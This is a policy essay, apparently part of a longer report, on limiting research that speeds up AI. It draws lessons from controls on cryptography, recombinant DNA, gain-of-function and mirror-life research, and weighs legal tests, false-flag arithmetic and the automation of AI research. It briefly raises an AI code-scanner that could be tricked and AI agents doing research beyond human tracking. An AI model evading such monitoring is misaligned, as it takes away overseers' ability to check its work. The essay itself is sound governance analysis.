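By 1974, three mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, but they told nobody outside the intelligence services. This secrecy did not stop American academics from finding the same ideas independently within a few years. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997.

Export rules gave the government more control over products than it had over papers. American law treated encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could easily export only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that rate, finding a 128-bit key, the length used in software Americans could buy at home, would have taken around 10^23 years.

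US export controls on encryption hurt American software companies and gave their foreign customers poor protection, while strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The State Department allowed the export of a textbook with encryption code printed in it but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters therefore printed the program as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned the pages.

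Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court because he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. In 1996 a federal court ruled that software can be speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 but limited its ruling to source code, the version that people write and read. The appeal court then withdrew that decision so it could hear the case again, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. As Mark and Scher point out, *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent.

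The government had begun to relax its export controls on encryption in 1996. President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. The department let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. Online shopping needed strong encryption by then, and foreign companies were ready to sell it. The old rules were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade keys, which many servers still accepted.

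Of the three fields, cryptography is the most like AI research. Cryptographers needed no rare materials or special buildings, they worked at many universities, and companies wanted their results. The government slowed the spread of strong encryption for years, but it hardly slowed the research. However, strong encryption protects its users, so its spread had a benefit that spreading a method for building dangerous AI might lack. And unlike cryptography research, the largest AI training runs need thousands of chips, which a government can count.

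### Restraint by the discoverers

Another case of researchers withholding their own results in cryptography came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

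Even an announcement without details tells other researchers that there is something to find. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* describes the dilemma of how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third laboratory may well do the same. But a short delay is still valuable, because newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

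Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is strongest for research that helps defenders prepare. It does not show that secrecy is useless, since the companies are relying on it to gain time.

A company that found a much cheaper way to train AI would face different incentives. It could keep the method secret and still use it to build stronger models, and the secrecy would protect its lead over competitors. Users also could not defend themselves by switching standards. The two companies gave up little by keeping quiet about broken codes, so their restraint is weak evidence that a developer would give up a profitable training method.

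### The constitutional limit on stopping publication

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (Aaron Scher also helped draft the MIRI treaty) see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable model for classifying AI research. But they expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint and presume it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

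To overcome that presumption, the government must prove that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded against *The Progressive*, but that ruling does not bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed it. Warren also had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs can do. Mark and Scher note that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power, and may not before a court has to decide.

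For papers that are not about AI, the test would be far harder to meet. Suppose officials in 1988 had foreseen that Aggarwal and Vitter's paper on sorting large files would help AI. To suppress it, they would have had to show that the damage would be direct and immediate. But the damage depended on other people inventing the transformer, adapting the paper's ideas to it, as FlashAttention did 34 years later, and then building something dangerous. Mark and Scher expect academic research to get the firmest protection and commercial research perhaps less. General-purpose research that universities publish openly would therefore be the hardest kind to restrict.

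Governments have more freedom to regulate what people build. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which only a machine can use. They believe a licensing requirement for releasing models could survive in court if the criteria were clear, decisions were prompt, applicants could appeal to a judge, and the government bore the burden of proof. In 2010 the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack when it upheld limits on speech that might help terrorist groups, so courts might also accept a forecast of harm as grounds for restricting a model's release.

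The MIRI draft treaty goes much further and would forbid anyone to publish or teach banned research. Joining the treaty would not remove the constitutional difficulty for the United States, whose courts do not let a treaty override the Constitution. A government could still refuse to fund the research, or ban the experiments instead of the papers, but a ban on experiments would be hard to apply to mathematics, where the work may consist only of writing.

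Any such system would also need a new law, because no American agency now has the authority to classify AI research. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary procedure would be too slow. An agency that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies can wait over 200 days for approval. If methods become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency nearly doubles during that wait. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from several of these procedures, including the period for public comment. But a chip designer or a mathematician could use that period to point out that a proposed rule covers their work by mistake.

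### Recombinant DNA

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that recombinant DNA, a technique that joins DNA from different organisms, might one day raise the same conflict over publication. Biologists had already limited experiments with the technique, but they had not restricted papers about it.

In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The participants agreed not to do a few experiments at all, including some with genes from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health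 (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

In 1978, strict rules on human DNA required a Harvard team to use a laboratory of the highest security to clone the human insulin gene, so the team flew to a British military site at Porton Down. Contamination with rat DNA ruined the work. The young company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and made human insulin that same year. Neither project was dangerous, so the main effect of the rules was to delay the team that used natural DNA.

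NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onwards as experiments accumulated without harm. Asilomar is often called a success for this reason, though the lack of harm was partly because the feared accidents were unlikely. The participants also set aside deliberate misuse, and the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

The Asilomar restrictions worked in a small research community that largely depended on one public funder. Its members also had a reason to cooperate, because they feared that Congress would impose stricter rules. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so the threat of losing a grant would not restrain them. Asilomar's graded precautions may be easier to apply to AI research, since they let experiments proceed under conditions that tighten as the expected risk rises. AI companies already apply a similar idea to finished models.

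### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, which biologists routinely do for harmless purposes. The dispute is about experiments that might make a dangerous virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish.

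In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review of experiments that funders expected to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects reached that review, because a project qualified only if funders predicted that result in advance.

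NIH had tried to handle this uncertainty with a numerical limit. In 2016 it allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to continue a project with altered bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, on condition that the researchers stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not reported a result as promptly as required, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The limit had the same weakness as the tenfold line in laser fusion, because the researchers could learn that they had crossed it only by doing the experiment.

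A broader policy was due to start in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work in the meantime. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Officials missed the September deadline for the replacement, so researchers had to plan without knowing the restriction's final terms.

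Research on dangerous viruses is in some ways easier to control than AI research, because the most dangerous viruses require special laboratories, few people have the training, and most of the funding is public. Even so, the United States has changed its policy on this research repeatedly since 2014. Regulators of AI research would also have to judge research by what it might produce, but there are many more AI researchers, and public funders play a much smaller role.

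### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and its DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

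The scientists proposed that nobody create a mirror bacterium and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. They wanted work on single mirror molecules to continue, because the body's enzymes break these down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs. Adamala had herself worked towards a mirror cell with a federal grant, but gave up that goal.

The debate since then has been about how far short of a mirror bacterium research should stop. One proposed boundary is the mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins inside the cell. Banning it would block a step that a mirror bacterium probably needs, but would also deprive chemists of an efficient way to make long mirror proteins for medicine. Banning only the finished bacterium would let chemists use mirror ribosomes, but would leave much less work between the last legal experiment and a mirror bacterium.

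Advocates of a ban on superintelligence similarly want to forbid one goal while allowing useful related research. Such a rule suits mirror life unusually well because a bacterium is either a mirror bacterium or not, building one would probably take at least a decade, and nobody earns money from trying. AI developers, by contrast, move towards more general systems in small steps. They can sell the product of each step, and there is no agreed test for which step is the last safe one.

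## Which lines hold across the cases

A limit on AI research needs a line between Muon and the numerical analysis behind it, and the same line has to work for chips, operating systems and brain maps. The table takes one advance from each of five fields:

| Advance | First purpose | Adaptation step | Delay | Gain for AI | Foreseeable at the start? | Value outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
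| Chips: general-purpose graphics cores, 2006 | Games, scientific computing | Training neural networks on GPUs, 2009 | 3 years | Training up to 70 times faster than on a CPU | Hardly, but clear by 2010 | Games, simulation |
| Systems: memory paging, 1962 | Sharing memory among programs | PagedAttention, 2023 | 61 years | 2 to 4 times as many requests served | No | Nearly every computer |
| Distributed training: federated averaging, 2016 | Private learning on phones | DiLoCo, 2023 | 7 years | 500 times less communication, no saving in compute | Only as AI for phones | Privacy |
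| Mathematics: Schulz's iteration, 1933 | Inverting matrices | Muon, 2024 | 91 years | Training 1.1 to 1.9 times as efficient | No | Navigation, numerical software |
| Neuroscience: recordings from cats' visual cortex, 1962 | Understanding vision | Neocognitron, 1980 | 18 years | Fewer parameters and examples needed, no overall figure | Hardly | Eye treatment for babies |

The delays vary too much to base a rule on. For example, a government could not hold back a result for ten years and then assume that AI researchers would have no use for it. A rule could not rely on the size of the gain either, because nobody knew it until the adaptation was finished. These five cases are also famous successes, chosen because they mattered to AI. A reviewer would see them among thousands of similar results that never mattered to AI.

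### Six ways to draw the line

A rule could depend on the researcher's purpose, the topic, who pays for or publishes the work, the compute it uses, its measured effect on AI, or whether the method works unchanged on other tasks. Each of these lines would miss something important and catch something that brings superintelligence no closer:

| Line | An advance it would miss | A harmless project it would catch |
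|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Memory paging | A hobbyist's hopeless plan to build superintelligence on a home computer |
| Topic | Schulz's iteration | The matrix method that is faster only for impossibly large matrices |
| Funder or place of publication | Muon, first published on its inventor's website | GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster |
| Compute above 10^22 FLOP | The original transformer | Stable Diffusion, the image generator |
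| Measured saving in training compute | DiLoCo | A trick that halves training costs, but only for tiny models on phones |
| Works unchanged on other tasks | File compression by byte pairs, which needed changes first | A better decision-tree method for scoring loans |

A rule based on purpose would exempt nearly all general-purpose research, including some that AI developers later rely on. In 2014 Michael Bauer, Sean Treichler and Alex Aiken published a way to speed up simulations of burning fuel on GPUs. An honest statement of their purpose would not have mentioned AI. A GPU runs its work in small groups of threads called warps, which normally all do the same job. Bauer's team gave different warps different jobs, so some could fetch data while others calculated. Nearly eleven years later, DeepSeek's engineers used the technique to manage communication between chips when they trained V3. It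 is the oldest of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and its experiments needed less than 1/200 of the computing power of one H100.

People whose purpose is to develop AI can also claim a different one. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez therefore recommends strict liability, under which a developer is responsible for creating a dangerous precursor whatever they intended. Product-safety law and export controls already work this way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes intent, so anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Both replace purpose with something an inspector can observe, so in practice they are rules about compute or capability.

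A list of topics is easier to publish and check. But a list that named fast matrix multiplication would have missed Schulz's iteration, and a list that named the whole branch of mathematics that includes both would also have covered the numerical methods engineers use to design bridges and aircraft.

Funding and publication leave records, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting them, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such restrictions would probably discourage a lot of AI research, but they wouldn't separate it from other research. Google pays for both Gemini and GenCast, and PagedAttention appeared at a conference on operating systems. A rule about publication also wouldn't affect methods that companies already keep secret.

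Compute is the only one of the six that an inspector could measure directly. Barnett considers a budget that resets at regular intervals, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. Based on the experiments in the original papers, excluding failed ones, 18 of the 36 innovations would have fit within one month's budget, and 25 within a year's. A compute limit also stops large projects unrelated to general AI. The draft treaty allows exceptions for these, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so officials would still have to judge a project's purpose.

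The measured effect on AI is closest to what worries supporters of a limit, but a reviewer can learn it only after someone has done the experiment. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit AI systems' capabilities than training compute, but chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. The effects of new methods are just as hard to predict.

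How much an innovation appears to help also depends on what is measured. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, as mathematically equivalent to the methods they replaced. They give the same answer with less memory, less time or a better division of work among chips. A test that counted only FLOP would show almost no gain for any of them, while a test that measured time would show a gain that varied from chip to chip.

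### Tests of generality

Benson-Tilsen suggested deliberately rough tests for a treaty committee, meant to prompt better ones. Under the most promising test, the committee would ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there.

This test would have done better than most on the transformer. Its inventors presented it as a translation system, but they also reported in the same paper that it worked well at analysing the grammar of English sentences with little change, which would have given a reviewer in 2017 a definite reason to look more closely. But the test would also flag many good statistical methods, because they too are useful across fields. For example, a method that predicts loan defaults often works just as well on crop yields.

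Two of Benson-Tilsen's other tests rely on what researchers say. One would require them to declare one specific task, and the other to explain their work's promise with reasons that apply only to their own subject. The inventors of the transformer could honestly have passed the first by naming translation. Schulz would have passed both, since he was studying matrix inversion for its own sake.

Another test would require researchers to show, by removing parts of a system, that it depends on knowledge of its field. The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 would probably pass, because it performs much worse without comparisons between related proteins. A network that reads X-rays might fail, because it usually has the same design as a network that recognises cats and differs only in its training pictures. The test would therefore ban much of the medical AI that the draft treaty is meant to protect.

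Benson-Tilsen also suggested banning automatic searches through very large spaces of possible algorithms. This would cover AlphaEvolve and Nvidia's coding agent, which both search for better programs, but also compilers that search for the shortest way to carry out a calculation on a phone. The last suggestion was to have a team of testers try to make the system do certain forbidden things. That could work for a finished model, but a paper about memory management has no system to test.

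### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate reviewer would make a great many mistakes, because so few papers matter. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 papers a year in the relevant fields, and 100 of them would substantially help AI. A reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. That makes 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so about 98% of the flags are wrong. In general,

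$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f\,(N-k)}{s\,k + f\,(N-k)}$$

where N is the number of papers, k is the number that matter, s is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of the others that the reviewer flags by mistake. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, less than one paper in a thousand.

These numbers are invented, and the 90% catch rate is generous. A reviewer reading about paging in 1962 or matrix inversion in 1933 would have had almost no chance of seeing a use in AI. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the papers that matter, 99.6% of the flags are wrong.

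Reviewing fewer papers helps a lot, but only if the ones that matter stay in the pool. The next table keeps the error rates the same and assumes that officials first discard papers with no connection to AI, then everything except new general methods for training it:

| Papers reviewed | Of these, papers that matter | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Important papers missed, out of 100 |
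|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 98% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 80 | 72 | 246 | 77% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 54 | 47 | 47% | 46 |

With the smallest pool, the reviewer wrongly flags about a hundredth as many papers but misses nearly half of the important ones. Most of the papers it misses were never in the pool.

A second reviewer could check every flag in the largest pool. If both reviewers had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, 81 correct flags and about 250 false ones would remain, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Real reviewers would do worse, because they have the same training and tend to overlook the same things.

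The harm from false flags depends on what happens after a flag. If each one delayed a project by three months, the full pool would lose about 1,250 years of project time every year. If researchers only had to send their results to an agency, the burden would be mostly paperwork. Supporters of a broad rule can reasonably accept thousands of mild false alarms to avoid one catastrophe, but thousands of prosecutions would be much harder to justify.

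### Restricting only the adaptation step

Much of the difficulty disappears if officials ignore the original research and wait for someone to adapt it to AI. A paper on paging does nothing for a language model until engineers write software like PagedAttention, and recognizing that software as AI research takes no foresight. A reviewer could have seen from the titles or abstracts that PagedAttention, DiLoCo and Muon were about AI when they were published. Research on operating systems, numerical analysis and vision could continue without review, and so could everything that depends on it.

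This argument holds well for systems research, mathematics and most neuroscience, but poorly for chips. Finer manufacturing and faster memory improve AI chips with hardly any adaptation, so there is almost no separate step to restrict. A government that wants to keep these advances from AI has to control who gets the chips. A complete brain emulation would be another exception, because the emulation might itself be the dangerous system.

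A rule about adaptation could hardly stop a determined programmer from trying a new method, because the adaptation step can be as small as Muon's few lines of code. But a method that works in a small test still has to work in a large run, and Muon did so only after Moonshot had changed it. Scher points out that researchers who must confirm their ideas at large scale are easier to detect. A rule about adaptation is therefore quite weak on its own, and adding a limit on large runs makes it much stronger.

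Work that speeds up AI can look like ordinary engineering. A payments company such as Klarna wants its transformers to train faster, and the same improvements could help a laboratory that wants to build superintelligence. An AI company that could no longer train new models might still serve its old ones, and its engineers would have good reason to make them run faster.

Scher suggests that an AI system could read all the code at high-risk organisations and report only whether it contains a new training method, without revealing trade secrets to inspectors. This suits the adaptation step because the reviewer looks at finished code and doesn't have to predict its uses. But false flags are a problem here too. If a company makes 2,000 changes to its code each day and the AI wrongly flags 5% of them, inspectors would have to investigate about 100 false reports a day from that company alone. They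 would also need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

The most serious objection is that AI systems are learning to adapt outside research to AI. A rule that covers a small number of specialists becomes much less effective if anyone with a capable model can ask it to apply an old result to a new training program.

### How much of the research AI can do

AI systems are good at some parts of this work and still poor at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running and serving models, the kind of code that PagedAttention required. Infobae's *OpenAI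 reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

Inventing a method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to find a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Two newer models that already knew of the technique did better but also did not fully solve the task. The newer models' result is more relevant to the adaptation step, because someone who adapts a general-purpose result starts from a published idea.

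The division between human ideas and machine labour is also becoming less clear. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. An official deciding who did the research on GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore reach different answers for different departments.

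The best evidence that AI is already speeding up the whole process is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. After an eleven-week investigation, METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so methods and data must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. As a rough illustration, suppose compute had been growing fivefold a year, methods had been improving threefold a year, and scores rise steadily with the logarithm of their product. An overall speedup of 1.9 would then mean that methods now improve about 34-fold a year, and even a speedup of 1.5 would mean about twelvefold.

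Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A reviewer who read only published papers would therefore miss some of the methods that matter most.

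Others doubt that the acceleration is so large or so general. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work records at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold speedup unless much of the extra work adds little or other parts of the process slow it down. But these doubts are mainly about how soon AI will do research alone, and a twofold speedup with people in charge is already enough to weaken a fixed limit much faster.

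### What changes when the researcher is a program

Several of the six lines depend on a human doing the research. A person who adapts a paper on file compression to train models knows they are working on AI. An agent told to make a company's software cheaper to run may find a better training method along the way, even though nobody at the company intended to do AI research. An agent also has no funder in the usual sense and need not publish anything. The lines based on compute and measured effect still work, because they depend on the experiment and not on who ran it.

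In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that rules focused on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate research, and that governments should try to prevent such models from being built. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Deleting the model afterwards would not solve this, because nobody can prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

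Scher describes a possible treaty rule to keep models from becoming capable researchers. Code could make up at most 5% of a model's training text, and the finished model would have to score below some limit on tests of AI research. The rule would be fairly precise, but people who use AI to maintain a website or analyse an experiment would lose a good deal, because they rely on the same coding skill that AI research does. Also, no test can yet establish the most a model can do.

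The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a narrower target. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers "pacing" too vague. In its version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to defences against misuse, or to spreading the AI that already exists.

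IFP sets five conditions for any policy adopted now. It should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile even if the danger proves small. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that others could easily misuse. A restriction on all chip manufacturing research would fail at least the first three. A rule that required companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would probably meet all five.

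This approach avoids nearly all the false flags, because it doesn't apply to mathematicians, chip engineers or neuroscientists unless they hand AI research over to AI. Muon would have been legal, since people invented it. But like Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds AI, it would not restrict human progress in methods, so it could not preserve a compute limit for long, nor is it meant to. IFP says paced development might still be much faster than today's, and does not think the evidence yet justifies slowing anything down. It also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to others.

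### The case for broad, narrow and no restrictions

The main argument for a broad rule is that some mistakes can't be undone. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research, because a published method stays published. A wrongly delayed paper can still appear later. Supporters can also point out that a rule about adaptation alone leaves thousands of useful results in print, where a secret project or an AI agent could pick them up. But a broad rule could do little about this, because most of those results are already public and the five cases suggest that reviewers wouldn't recognise the next ones. Broad restrictions would have more effect on research that is openly about AI, because reviewers could more easily recognise its relevance.

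How long a restriction lasts also matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that broad restrictions give up many of AI's benefits, and that most proposals therefore plan for the restrictions to end. A halt on chip research, for example, gives up more the longer it lasts. Someone could consistently support a broad rule for a short period and oppose making it permanent. The case for a temporary rule depends largely on whether governments would agree in advance on the conditions for lifting it.

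A narrow rule is easier to defend in court and to researchers, and it would probably last longer because fewer people would have reason to fight it. Its supporters have to accept that it will fail sometimes. They also need the limit on large training runs to hold, since the rule alone does little against small experiments.

Opponents of any restriction start with the benefits of AI. IFP, which is open to limits, also warns that slowing frontier AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect, but the case against restriction does not depend on Huang's financial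 interest. If AI progresses as unevenly as Naam believes, a government could suppress a lot of useful research to prevent a danger that is still far away.

The other main argument against any restrictions is rivalry with other countries. A commenter on *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* compared a ban on general AI to imperial China's controls on gunpowder, which the commenter said left the country helpless against foreign armies centuries later. That history is doubtful, since Ming armies used firearms widely, but the worry is reasonable, especially for a country that restricts its own researchers while others continue. An agreement that also bound its rivals would address this worry, but only if each country could check what both the others' scientists and their AI systems were working on.
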